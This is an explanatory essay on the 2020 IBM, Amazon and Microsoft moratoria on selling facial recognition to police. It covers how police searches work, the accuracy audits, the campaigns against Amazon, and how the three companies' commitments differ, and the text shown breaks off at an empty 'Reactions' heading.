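# The 2020 corporate moratoria on selling facial recognition to police, and what they suggest for jointly withholding AI model weights

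## Police facial recognition and its suppliers before June 2020

Between 8 and 11 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced a moratorium on providing facial recognition to police. A moratorium here is a company's announced suspension of a sale or use for a fixed time, until a condition is met, or until further notice. The episode interests people who want AI developers to agree not to publish the weights of dangerous models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. These people find the episode relevant because rival firms seldom stop selling the same product in the same week, and because other suppliers kept selling facial recognition to police.

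How much the moratoria could change depended on what police already had and who had sold it to them.

### How a police search works

An investigator starts with a probe photo of an unidentified person, often a still from a surveillance camera. The software locates the face and converts it into a template, a string of numbers that a neural network computes from the facial features. It has already made a template of every photo in the gallery, the database of known faces. Police galleries usually hold booking photos (mugshots), and in about half of US states police can also search driver's licence photos. The software compares the probe's template with those in the gallery and gives each comparison a similarity score.

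A person then has to look through the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) says the software can return either a fixed number of the closest faces or every face that scores above a match threshold. When a police agency submits a probe photo, the FBI's national mugshot system searches more than 38 million photos and returns a fixed number of candidates, 20 by default (the range is 2 to 50). An officer compares the candidates with the probe by eye, and the FBI forbids agencies to make an arrest on the search result alone.

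Human review is a limited safeguard against false matches. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which professional examiners compared a probe photo with the eight most similar passport photos from a gallery of over a million, and were right about 70% of the time. Another study it reviews found that longer candidate lists made examiners less accurate. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, the Michigan State Police examiner picked the ninth of 243 candidates. Many agencies had no specialist to do this work. *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 survey for which Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology sent more than 100 records requests to police departments, found only eight systems in which specialist staff reviewed and narrowed the candidates.

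A police agency that changes facial recognition vendors keeps its photo gallery, and the new vendor's software can compute new templates from those photos. The old templates do not carry over. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, found that vendors used proprietary formats, with templates ranging from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, and saw no prospect of a standard format. Similarity scores do not carry over either. They are not probabilities, and a score from one company's system has no meaning in another's.

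Everything so far describes one-to-many search, or identification, which compares one face with a whole database to find out who the person is. Unlocking a phone uses one-to-one verification, which compares a face with a single stored image to confirm a claimed identity. As the *Biometric Technology Report* (2024) by the US homeland security and justice departments and the White House science office notes, police have less use for verification than for identification. A person in a surveillance image has not claimed an identity that police could verify.

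Face analysis is a separate technology that estimates traits such as age or gender without identifying the person. People often conflated it with identification in debates from 2018 to 2020. The best-known academic audit of IBM's and Microsoft's software measured how accurately it classified gender, which is only indirect evidence of how well a search finds a suspect.

### What a threshold gains and loses

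A false match is a reported match between images of two different people. How many to expect depends on the size of the gallery as well as on the software. If the software compares the probe with each gallery photo in turn, then:

expected false matches per search = gallery size × false match rate per comparison

Software that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000 might be acceptable for a one-to-one check. But if a county uses it to search 500,000 faces on file, each search makes 500,000 comparisons and produces about five false matches, whether or not the person police want is on file. Raising the match threshold until the false match rate falls to one in ten million would reduce this to one false match in every twenty searches, on average.

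The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tests the industry's algorithms. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a related formula for the chance that a search produces any false match. With N faces in the gallery and a false match rate of f, the chance is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is over 99% at the looser threshold in the example and about 5% at the stricter one. The formula does not fit a significant minority of algorithms, which search without making N separate comparisons. Some of these keep false matches from increasing with gallery size. For algorithms the formula does not fit, only a trial on a real gallery can measure the chance of a false match.

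The false match rate is also an average. Where it differs between demographic groups, NIST calculates the expected number of false matches by multiplying the size of each group in the gallery by the rate at which the probe's group falsely matches with it, then adding the results. Even if the rate were the same for every group, members of a group that police had arrested and photographed more often would make up more of the gallery and turn up more often as false matches.

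A stricter threshold discards more true matches, because the right person's photo may score low if it is old or of poor quality. Grother and colleagues measured this on a gallery of 12 million people. With good portrait photos and no threshold, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in close to 0.1% of searches. When the threshold was strict enough that only one in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery produced a false match, the two best algorithms missed between 4% and 7% of the people in it. The other leading algorithms missed more than 10%. The photos were mostly mugshots, taken with the subject facing the camera and an attendant present, and the algorithms would miss more people in surveillance stills.

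Investigators have generally avoided choosing a threshold by setting it at zero and relying on the person who reads the list of candidates. As a result, a search for someone who is not in the gallery still returns a full list, and all the candidates on it are wrong.

Amazon advised police to set a 99% threshold when using Rekognition, its image analysis service. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told Gizmodo that it did not set or use one. Business Insider reported that the office's deputies saw five possible matches for each search, whatever the scores, and were not shown the scores. According to *About-Face*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, Amazon had worked with the county to develop this kind of system, so it is hard to blame the customer alone for the gap between advice and practice.

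Larger galleries also produce more convincing wrong matches. Argueta and colleagues searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots and put the closest wrong match in a six-photo lineup. As the gallery grew, mock witnesses picked the innocent person more often and with more confidence. The experiment used only eight target faces, all of African-American men, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the direction is expected because a larger gallery is more likely to contain a close lookalike.

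### Who supplied the police

Some long-standing companies, such as NEC of Japan, Cognitec of Germany and Idemia of France, write the matching algorithm, and identification is a core business for them. They compete on NIST's tests, where NEC was one of the two leaders at strict thresholds in early 2020. These specialists have continued to compete since then, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced first place in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million identities.

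Police often bought facial recognition from integrators, companies that build another company's algorithm into a product with the database, screens and support that an agency needs. DataWorks Plus of South Carolina supplied police with software that used NEC's algorithm. FaceFirst sold police a product built on Cognitec's. In its 2015 contract with a San Diego regional agency, quoted in The Perpetual Line-Up, FaceFirst made no promises about the accuracy of its facial recognition. Because one algorithm can reach police under several brand names, a list of vendors does not show which algorithms police used.

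Amazon instead sold a cloud service. A customer uploads its photos to Amazon's computers and pays for what it uses, with no large upfront purchase. Washington County paid $400 to load 305,000 booking photos and $6 a month after that, according to an email that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained and HeraldNet's *ACLU: Amazon shouldn’t sell face recognition tech to police* reported. In all these arrangements, the agency supplied the gallery. Clearview AI, a newer company, supplied its own gallery, built from images on the public internet.

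The research firm Gartner counted more than 80 facial recognition vendors in 2019, according to CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face*. That count is worldwide and includes companies that offer only one-to-one verification, so fewer vendors had a product that a US detective could use, though it is unclear how many.

The standard estimate of police access to facial recognition comes from Georgetown's *The Perpetual Line-Up*. Its "Deployment" chapter estimated from a survey that 3,947 state and local agencies, 25.6% of the national total, could run or request searches or had the option of doing so. This total includes agencies that would first have had to ask for access, complete training or sign an agreement. CNN omitted that qualification in 2020 when it reported that one in four departments "had access". Georgetown also estimated that the galleries open to police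 searches held photos of at least 117 million adults, about half the adult population.

Most of those agencies used a shared system instead of buying their own. The system that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida began setting up in 2001 served 242 agencies by 2016 and handled around 8,000 searches a month. Pennsylvania's was open to all 1,020 law enforcement agencies in the state, and officials from more than 500 of them used it. A vendor reached hundreds of departments by winning one such contract and hardly any without one.

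The specialists seem to have held most of these contracts. A policy associate at the Georgetown center told the Wall Street Journal that companies people have never heard of held most of the law enforcement contracts, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*. Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at Gartner, told CNN that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft were innovators but "not very significant players in the product market". Neither judgment comes with a market-share figure, but one person had studied the market through police records and the other through vendors, and the little public information about the three firms' own sales is consistent with both judgments.

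### What Amazon, Microsoft and IBM sold to police

Amazon has the best-documented police business of the three, nearly all of it in one county. It launched Rekognition in November 2016, and within days Chris Adzima, an analyst at the Washington County Sheriff's Office, had uploaded 300,000 mugshots, according to Route Fifty's *How One Law Enforcement Agency Is Using Facial Recognition to Identify Suspects* (2017). The Daily Herald describes the office as the first US law enforcement agency known to use the service, from late 2017. Deputies had a mobile app and tried it on camera stills, witness sketches, unconscious suspects and dead bodies. More than 150 officers ran over 1,000 searches in a year, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*. At the rate Georgetown recorded, Pinellas County's users would have run 1,000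 in about four days. The Washington County office credited the system with dozens of arrests.

The ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement* reports that Orlando, Florida, had run Rekognition on footage from the city's cameras, and that agencies in California and Arizona had shown interest. Gizmodo nevertheless described Washington County as the only known police client, and Amazon refused to say whether it had more. Even a full list of Amazon's direct customers might have missed some police users. Human Rights Watch's *Are US Police Disclosing Use of Amazon’s Face Recognition Technology* (2018) points out that Motorola, which sells equipment to police, also had access to Rekognition. A department could in principle have used Amazon's software through such a supplier without being a direct customer of Amazon.

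Microsoft said in June 2020 that it had no US police customers for facial recognition. The following week its president, Brad Smith, said it did not sell the technology to federal law enforcement agencies either, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won’t commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*. But emails that the ACLU obtained in a lawsuit show that Microsoft pitched its product to the Drug Enforcement Administration and trained staff there between September 2017 and December 2018. The agency ran a pilot but had not bought the product by November 2018, because the FBI's use of similar technology had drawn criticism.

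Microsoft submitted algorithms to NIST for testing, and its 2018 entries ranked first or second on most measures among those from about 150 companies. IBM and Amazon never took part, so there is no comparable score for the only one of the three companies' products that a police department is known to have used. Microsoft is best thought of as a capable company that could have entered the police market in earnest, so its 2020 moratorium withheld future sales.

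IBM's facial recognition business was small, and little public information about it exists. It brought in no significant revenue, according to a CNBC report cited by SiliconANGLE (2020). IBM told Axios (*IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020) that it would stop marketing, selling and updating the products but would support existing clients as needed. So it had some clients, though they may not have included police.

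The missing figures limit what anyone can say about the moratoria's effect. Amazon did not disclose how many police customers it had, and Georgetown's estimate was four years old by June 2020 and measured access, not purchases. In October 2020 the Congressional Research Service still said it was unknown how often and how widely facial recognition was used across the criminal justice system. Calculating leakage, the share of withheld sales that other suppliers take up, requires knowing what the three companies were selling to police before the moratoria or would have sold without them. Microsoft said it was selling police no facial recognition beforehand. For Amazon, the public record shows only one sheriff's office paying a few dollars a month, and any other police sales are undisclosed.

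## Audits, campaigns and earlier refusals, 2018 to May 2020

Selling facial recognition to police earned IBM, Amazon and Microsoft little money, and from 2018 it also brought them bad publicity. Researchers found that the companies' face software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The tests covered software from 2017 to 2019, so their error rates do not describe what vendors sell today. Campaigners also discovered that Amazon was seeking police customers and asked it to stop.

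### Errors in classifying gender

The best-known test, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), measured how often three commercial services mistook women for men or men for women, not how well they matched faces. The services came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii.

Existing photo collections were too skewed for the purpose. In one US government benchmark, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers counted three as lighter and three as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the three services.

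The overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM, but they varied widely by skin type and gender. IBM's service misclassified 0.3% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether worse photographs of the African politicians explained the gap by looking separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were of consistent quality and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's service made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women in this group, but it got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong, so photo quality could not be the whole explanation. The researchers did not blame skin tone alone either, because it may go along with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training photos.

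The researchers had sent the companies their results in December 2017, about two months before publication. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ each took about six months. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Kairos, a small facial recognition company, and Amazon, whose sales to police had become public by then.

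| Company | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |

Raji and Buolamwini credited much of the improvement to the public naming of companies. That is plausible, since IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they released their new versions. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the figures cannot show whether those two were improving without the publicity. The three companies may also have tuned their software to portraits of this kind, in which case the gains would be smaller on other photos.

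IBM benefited much less from its repairs than Microsoft did. The follow-up audit found an error rate of 17% for darker-skinned women, while IBM reported about 3.5% on its own version of the test. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers above a 99% confidence threshold. IBM also assembled a more diverse collection of face photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The people who had uploaded the photos had not agreed to their use in facial recognition, so IBM's attempt to reduce bias also created a privacy problem.

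Amazon had the worst result of the five and disputed the test. In January 2019 Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, replied that Raji and Buolamwini had used an outdated version and had tested face analysis, whereas police searches use face comparison. He said that the accuracy of one does not indicate the accuracy of the other. He also wrote that Amazon, in its own test, had compared parliamentarians' photos with a million other faces and found no false matches at a 99% threshold.

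Wood was right about the distinction. The US government's own testers, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), made the same complaint later that year in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They noted that people had widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not evaluated. Amazon's 31.4% therefore does not estimate how often a police search would return the wrong person. It did give buyers a reason to ask for a test of the matching software, because developers train both gender classifiers and matching software on collections of face photos, and the same groups may be missing from both collections.

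### Errors in matching faces

The ACLU tested Amazon's face-matching software, Rekognition. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the organisation loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into the software and searched them for every member of the House and Senate. The software reported matches for 28 members, all false. The test cost $12.33.

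People of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress. With only 28 false matches, that difference is suggestive at best, and it may not come from the software alone. Snow gave no racial breakdown of the arrest photos. If Black people were overrepresented in them, Black members of Congress had more potential lookalikes.

The 28 false matches represent a low error rate per comparison, but even that rate would produce frequent false matches in a large police gallery. Searching for about 535 people among 25,000 photos takes some 13.4 million comparisons, so Rekognition made roughly one false match per 480,000 comparisons. At the same error rate, and if false matches rose in proportion to the gallery, ten searches of the roughly 300,000 photos in Washington County, Oregon, would produce about six false matches.

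Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default match threshold of 80%, which the company considered suitable for everyday uses but not for police work. An Amazon spokesperson said the company advised police to use at least 95%, and Wood later gave the figure as 99%. He reported that Amazon had searched for the members of Congress in a gallery of 850,000 faces at that setting and found no false matches. He did not report how many true matches the stricter threshold would have missed.

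Both results can be correct, but the ACLU's test was closer to police practice. Its 80% threshold was still stricter than the practice in Washington County, where the sheriff's office used no threshold. The test left out the officer who compares the candidates with the probe photo, so it measured how often the software suggests the wrong person. Several more steps come between a wrong suggestion and a wrongful arrest.

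In December 2019 NIST published by far the largest study of how facial recognition errors vary between demographic groups. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, taken from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. The most quoted result was that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. NIST explained in its summary that this range came from one-to-one verification. Women also had more false matches than men, usually two to five times as many. The rate of failures to match two photos of the same person varied much less between groups, often by less than a factor of three.

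Some algorithms from China did at least as well on East Asian faces as on white ones. That points to training data as a cause, although NIST did not investigate causes.

NIST's one-to-many tests are better evidence about police searches. They used a database of 1.6 million US mugshots, and Black women had the highest rate of false matches. With many algorithms, their rate at a fixed threshold was around ten times that of the comparison group. But Grother and colleagues detected no such difference in several of the most accurate algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC. So the specialist companies that already supplied police were better able than Amazon to respond to claims of racial bias, at least for the prototypes they sent to NIST.

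Differences in false match rates also matter less when police set no threshold, because a search then returns the same number of candidates whoever is in the photo. The software can still do harm by ranking candidates badly. Grother and colleagues suggested that high similarity scores between different Black women might push the right woman out of first place. They used no surveillance images, so their study does not show how large the differences are for the blurry stills that investigators often start from.

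Harwell (2019), in *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems*, reported that Amazon said it stayed out of NIST's tests because the tests could not easily examine a cloud service. Patrick Grother, who led the study, answered that other companies with cloud services, including Microsoft, had managed to take part, and that Amazon was still welcome to do so. Amazon's defence therefore rested on tests it had run itself.

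NIST still finds that error rates differ between demographic groups. Its *FRTE Demographics* tracks how error rates in one-to-one verification vary with age, sex and race, in a table last updated in March 2025. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that the differences persisted in the September 2026 results, although the leading algorithms had changed. These results are for verification, but a police department would need figures for one-to-many searches with its own software.

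### Pressure on Amazon

The large cloud companies' systems were easy to test because anyone could open an account and use them. The ACLU ran photos through Amazon's Rekognition this way at little cost. NEC and Idemia sold mostly through contracts, so outside researchers had no comparable access to their systems. They also had no online shoppers who might think less of them after a bad test result.

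Amazon became the main target in May 2018, when the ACLU published emails about the company's dealings with Washington County and with Orlando, Florida. By late July, according to Snow, nearly 70 civil rights groups, more than 400 academics and over 150,000 members of the public had asked Amazon to stop providing the technology to governments. The test on Congress then gave lawmakers a personal reason to care. Two of the 28, Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to ask for a meeting.

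In June 2018, some Amazon employees also circulated a letter to Bezos asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement and to stop providing cloud services to Palantir, a data analysis company that worked for the US immigration enforcement agency. That October, an anonymous employee wrote that the letter had 450 signatures, in a company with more than half a million workers. Google had faced far more internal opposition in spring 2018, when about 4,000 of its much smaller staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew that contract. Amazon told its employees in November that it would keep selling facial recognition to police.

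Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about facial recognition at the company's annual meeting in May 2019. A group of investors, including an order of Catholic nuns, had submitted them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let Amazon leave them off the ballot. One asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to governments unless its board concluded, with the help of independent evidence, that it did not contribute to violations of civil and human rights. It won 2.4% of the vote. The other asked for an independent study of the risks and won 27.5%, so far more investors supported studying the risks than restricting sales. Neither proposal would have bound the board even with a majority. Bezos controlled about 16% of the shares, which made a majority hard to reach but does not explain a result as low as 2.4%.

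Criticism had spread beyond activists by the time the vote failed, and it continued afterward. In April 2019 more than two dozen AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, published a reply to Wood and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. San Francisco and three other cities banned official use of facial recognition that year.

There is no public evidence that Amazon lost significant business over any of this. But its known police revenue was tiny, so it could have given up police sales at little cost. Until June 2020 it did not want to, and its executives presented the issue as misuse by customers, which good guidance and eventually legislation could handle.

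### Companies that had already refused

Google took a different approach in December 2018, when Kent Walker, then its senior vice president for global affairs, announced that its cloud business would not offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. The decision applied to all customers, not just police, and had no end date. It was also easier than withdrawing an existing product, because Google had no such service on the market. The company had been wary of the technology since at least 2011, when its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said it had built a face recognition product and decided not to release it. In June 2019 Axon, the largest US maker of police body cameras, ruled out face matching in its cameras.

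Microsoft kept selling facial recognition but turned down some customers. In April 2019 its president, Brad Smith, told a conference at Stanford University that the company had rejected a request from a California law enforcement agency, which wanted the software in officers' cars and body cameras to run a search on everyone they pulled over. Smith objected that the software had been trained mostly on photos of white men and would lead officers to detain innocent women and minorities more often. Microsoft had also refused to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that the campaign group Freedom House rated "not free". But it agreed to supply an American prison, because it thought the limited setting made the risks acceptable.

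These were judgments about particular uses, and they fit the evidence on accuracy reasonably well. If police run a search on everyone an officer stops, many of those people will not be in the gallery, and searching for them can only return a false match or no match. Prison staff know who their inmates are and can photograph them properly.

In March 2020 Microsoft gave up its stake in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company that had drawn criticism over its work at checkpoints in the West Bank. An audit Microsoft commissioned did not find that AnyVision's technology was powering mass surveillance there. Microsoft nevertheless said it would stop buying minority stakes in facial recognition companies, because such a stake gave it too little control over how the companies used the technology.

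Smith argued in two 2018 essays that refusals of this kind could not solve the problem. In July he wrote that if one company or several changed their practices, governments could still buy from others, at home or abroad, and keep using the technology in ways that the public might reject. In December he added that a company loses sales when it turns down irresponsible customers whom its rivals accept, and that the rivals' success puts pressure on it to lower its own standards. Smith called this a "commercial race to the bottom" and argued that only a law binding every supplier could prevent it.

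The argument that restraint by one firm achieves nothing suits a company that wants to keep selling, because the company can support regulation and carry on until it arrives. Microsoft was pitching facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration while Smith was writing both essays. Microsoft also had good reason to welcome a law that required independent testing, given its results in NIST's tests.

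Neither point makes Smith's prediction wrong. His argument depends on the buyer having other suppliers, and in 2018 American police had plenty. The argument is weaker where few companies can make the product, or where one supplier's refusal persuades others to refuse as well. Microsoft never named the California agency it had turned down, so outsiders cannot test the argument by checking whether that agency bought the software from someone else.

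## The three announcements of 8 to 11 June 2020

IBM announced its moratorium in a letter to Congress, Amazon in a blog post and Microsoft in a live interview. The companies committed themselves to quite different things, although their announcements are easily mistaken for the same decision. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, wrote that Microsoft had joined the other two in barring police from its technology, but also reported that Microsoft had no US police customers.

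### IBM's letter, Monday 8 June

Arvind Krishna, IBM's newly promoted chief executive, wrote to five Democrats behind the Justice in Policing Act, a police reform bill introduced the same day. In most of the letter (IBM, 2020), he asked Congress to change the legal immunity that shields police officers from lawsuits, set up a federal registry of police misconduct and fund job training. He dealt with IBM's own products in one sentence: "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software."

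Krishna named no date or event that would end the moratorium. He called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" law enforcement should use facial recognition, but did not ask for a ban on police use. He also recommended body cameras and data analytics to make policing more transparent.

He used the present tense because IBM had already begun to withdraw. The company told Axios that it had reached the decision over a period of months and had informed customers before announcing it publicly. According to Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020), IBM had been gradually rolling back the service for existing clients. It had also stopped researching, developing and selling facial recognition for any client, and did not use it itself. IBM had promised to support existing clients as needed, so those that already had the software did not lose it immediately.

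IBM mentioned ending research and development only to reporters. The letter is narrower, mainly because of the words "general purpose", which could mean any facial recognition product or only off-the-shelf software that customers can use as they like. On the second reading, IBM could still build a custom system for a police force. AI Business asked the company what the phrase meant and whether it would still do custom work for governments and law enforcement, but got no answer. The second "IBM" in the sentence also leaves open whether the company could supply another firm's algorithm, as integrators do. Krishna did say that IBM opposed the use of other vendors' facial recognition for mass surveillance, racial profiling and human rights violations, but a company can hold that view and still sell a system for ordinary criminal investigations. The ambiguity became a public dispute in 2023, when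 IBM signed a contract for a British government matching platform and said that this was consistent with the letter, as Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*.

IBM had tested its software with the New York Police Department, which had since used other vendors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In wake of George Floyd’s death, IBM gets out of the facial recognition business* (2020). The newspaper could not establish whether IBM had contracts with other government agencies.

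### Amazon's post, Wednesday 10 June

Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* is two paragraphs long and names no author. The company suspended police use of its facial recognition for a year, hoping to give Congress time to pass rules. It did not explain why it was acting after two years of refusing to do so.

Amazon made an exception for organisations that use Rekognition to rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families. It named the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, Marinus Analytics, and Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse. Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police* describes Marinus as a company that provides law enforcement with tools against human trafficking. So police could apparently still benefit from Amazon's software in such cases, as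 long as they went through another company.

Amazon's announcement referred to police "use" of its facial recognition, while IBM's and Microsoft's referred to what the companies would offer or sell. A ban on use also covers customers who already have the product, and Amazon's had an effect within hours. Pisani and O'Brien (2020), in *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year*, reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County said on the Wednesday that it was suspending its use of facial recognition indefinitely. They also quoted Clare Garvie, a Georgetown researcher whose public records requests had turned up only two US agencies that had used or tested Rekognition, the sheriff's office and the Orlando police, who had decided against it. Garvie called the moratorium "an important symbolic step" that did little to change the market. Another news story that week,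 *Amazon won't say if its facial recognition moratorium applies to the feds* (2020), described Amazon as by far the biggest of the companies supplying police with facial recognition, which Garvie's findings do not support.

On 16 June Jimmy Gomez, one of the members of Congress whom Rekognition had falsely matched in the ACLU's 2018 test, sent Jeff Bezos questions that the post had left unanswered. Gomez (2020) asked whether Amazon would stop selling Rekognition to police during the year, whether the moratorium covered existing contracts, and whether Amazon would keep developing the software. He also asked whether Amazon would submit it to the US government's tests before resuming sales, and what would happen if Congress passed no law in time. He then repeated 11 earlier requests, dating back to July 2018, including one for records of every law enforcement and intelligence agency with which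 Amazon had discussed Rekognition.

### Microsoft's interview, Thursday 11 June

By Wednesday evening, Microsoft was the only one of the three yet to announce anything. Joy Buolamwini, who had led the *Gender Shades* audit, said it needed to take a stand, and the ACLU urged it to follow the others. About 250 Microsoft employees had reportedly signed a letter asking the company to end its police contracts.

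Brad Smith responded the next day in an interview with the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius. According to the transcript in *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (Bekker, 2020), Smith said that Microsoft did not sell facial recognition to US police departments and would not until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". He praised IBM and Amazon but warned against leaving the market to less responsible companies.

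Smith also promised "additional review factors" for other uses of the technology, without saying what they were. Microsoft kept secret the criteria its internal committee used to decide whether to sell to particular customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much stricter the new review would be.

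Smith also did not explain what would make a law "grounded in human rights", so Microsoft could decide when its condition had been met. He gave a clue a week later, when he told an interviewer that Washington State's new law could serve as a model for the federal government. That law allows police to use facial recognition. FedScoop reported that it requires them to get a warrant except in emergencies, and requires vendors to let others test their products. Microsoft was waiting for Congress to regulate sales to police, after which it could enter the market, but many of the campaigners who had pressed it to stop wanted Congress to ban those sales altogether.

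### How the terms compare

| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product covered | "General purpose" facial recognition and face analysis software | Amazon's facial recognition technology | Facial recognition technology |
| Customers covered | All | Police | Police departments |
| Country | No limit stated | No limit stated | United States |
| Duration | Indefinite | One year | Until a national law is in place |
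| Exceptions | Support for existing clients as needed | Groups working on trafficking and missing children | None stated |
| Exit condition | None | The end of the year | A national law "grounded in human rights" |
| Business given up | A product line with little revenue; police customers unknown | One known police user; any others undisclosed | No current police sales, only possible future ones |

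The differences between the companies' exit conditions would matter most if Congress did nothing. Amazon would be free to return to the police market in June 2021, while Microsoft would have to stay out until a law passed. If Congress passed a law within months, Microsoft could start selling at once, but Amazon had not said whether a law would end its moratorium early. IBM had tied its decision to neither a date nor a law, though it had not promised to stay out permanently.

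Amazon was the only one of the three companies known to have taken a working product away from a police agency, but its moratorium was the shortest. Microsoft's promise could last indefinitely, but the company gave up no existing police sales. IBM withdrew from the most customers, although the business had earned it very little.

Read literally, "police departments" excludes prisons, one of which Microsoft had earlier agreed to supply. It arguably excludes sheriffs' offices too, although Washington County's sheriff evidently took Amazon's word "police" to include his office. Smith's promise also did not apply to police outside the United States.

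The companies gave outsiders few ways to check whether they kept their commitments. BuzzFeed News asked them which police departments had used their facial recognition, and all three refused to say.

### The gap for federal agencies

Neither Amazon nor Microsoft said in its announcement whether its moratorium applied to federal agencies such as the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). IBM's withdrawal applied to all customers, including these agencies, though it is unclear whether it covered custom work.

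Amazon had pitched Rekognition to ICE, and Andy Jassy, then head of its cloud business, had said in 2019 that the company would provide it to any government department. Amazon spokesperson Kristin Brown declined to say whether the moratorium applied to federal law enforcement. It is uncertain whether any federal agency was using the service. Consumer Reports' *IBM Exits Facial Recognition Business, Citing Concerns Over Racial Bias* lists ICE among Rekognition's users, but other reports from that month mention only the pitch.

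The evidence about Microsoft came from a lawsuit. The ACLU and its Massachusetts branch asked the DEA and the FBI for records on facial recognition in January 2019 and sued for them that October (ACLU of Massachusetts, *DEA and FBI use of face surveillance technology*, 2020). On 17 June 2020, six days after Smith's interview, the ACLU published emails between Microsoft and the DEA.

The emails show that DEA staff visited a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, in November 2017, where Microsoft demonstrated cloud services including translation, transcription, and a tool for finding similar faces and building a face database. Afterwards a Microsoft employee asked when they could take the next step towards a prototype. Another employee asked the agency for a meeting in November 2018, four months after Smith publicly called for regulation because of the risks of racial profiling and misidentification.

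It is less clear how far the DEA got with the technology. The ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* states that the agency piloted it, but BuzzFeed News could not tell from the emails whether anyone had built a prototype. Demonstrations, training and a free pilot are not sales, so Microsoft could have provided all three without breaking a promise not to "sell", even one that covered federal agencies.

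In an interview with Politico on 18 June, Smith said that Microsoft had no federal law enforcement customers for facial recognition, but he would not commit to keeping it that way. He promised only that Microsoft would not allow uses that put people's fundamental rights at risk, and pointed out that the federal government does much besides law enforcement. Microsoft would therefore go on judging federal customers case by case, as it had judged all its customers before June. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Facial Recognition Stance* (2020) called his original pledge "a bit hollow or misleadingly narrow". The pledge was certainly narrow, since it covered only "police departments".

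The omission mattered more than usual that month because the Justice Department had given the DEA permission to enforce federal law against crimes arising from the Floyd protests. One of the agencies policing those protests was therefore outside Microsoft's promise and possibly outside Amazon's. ICE had already used facial recognition to search millions of driver's licence photos, as Michigan Public's *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) noted.

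### Reactions

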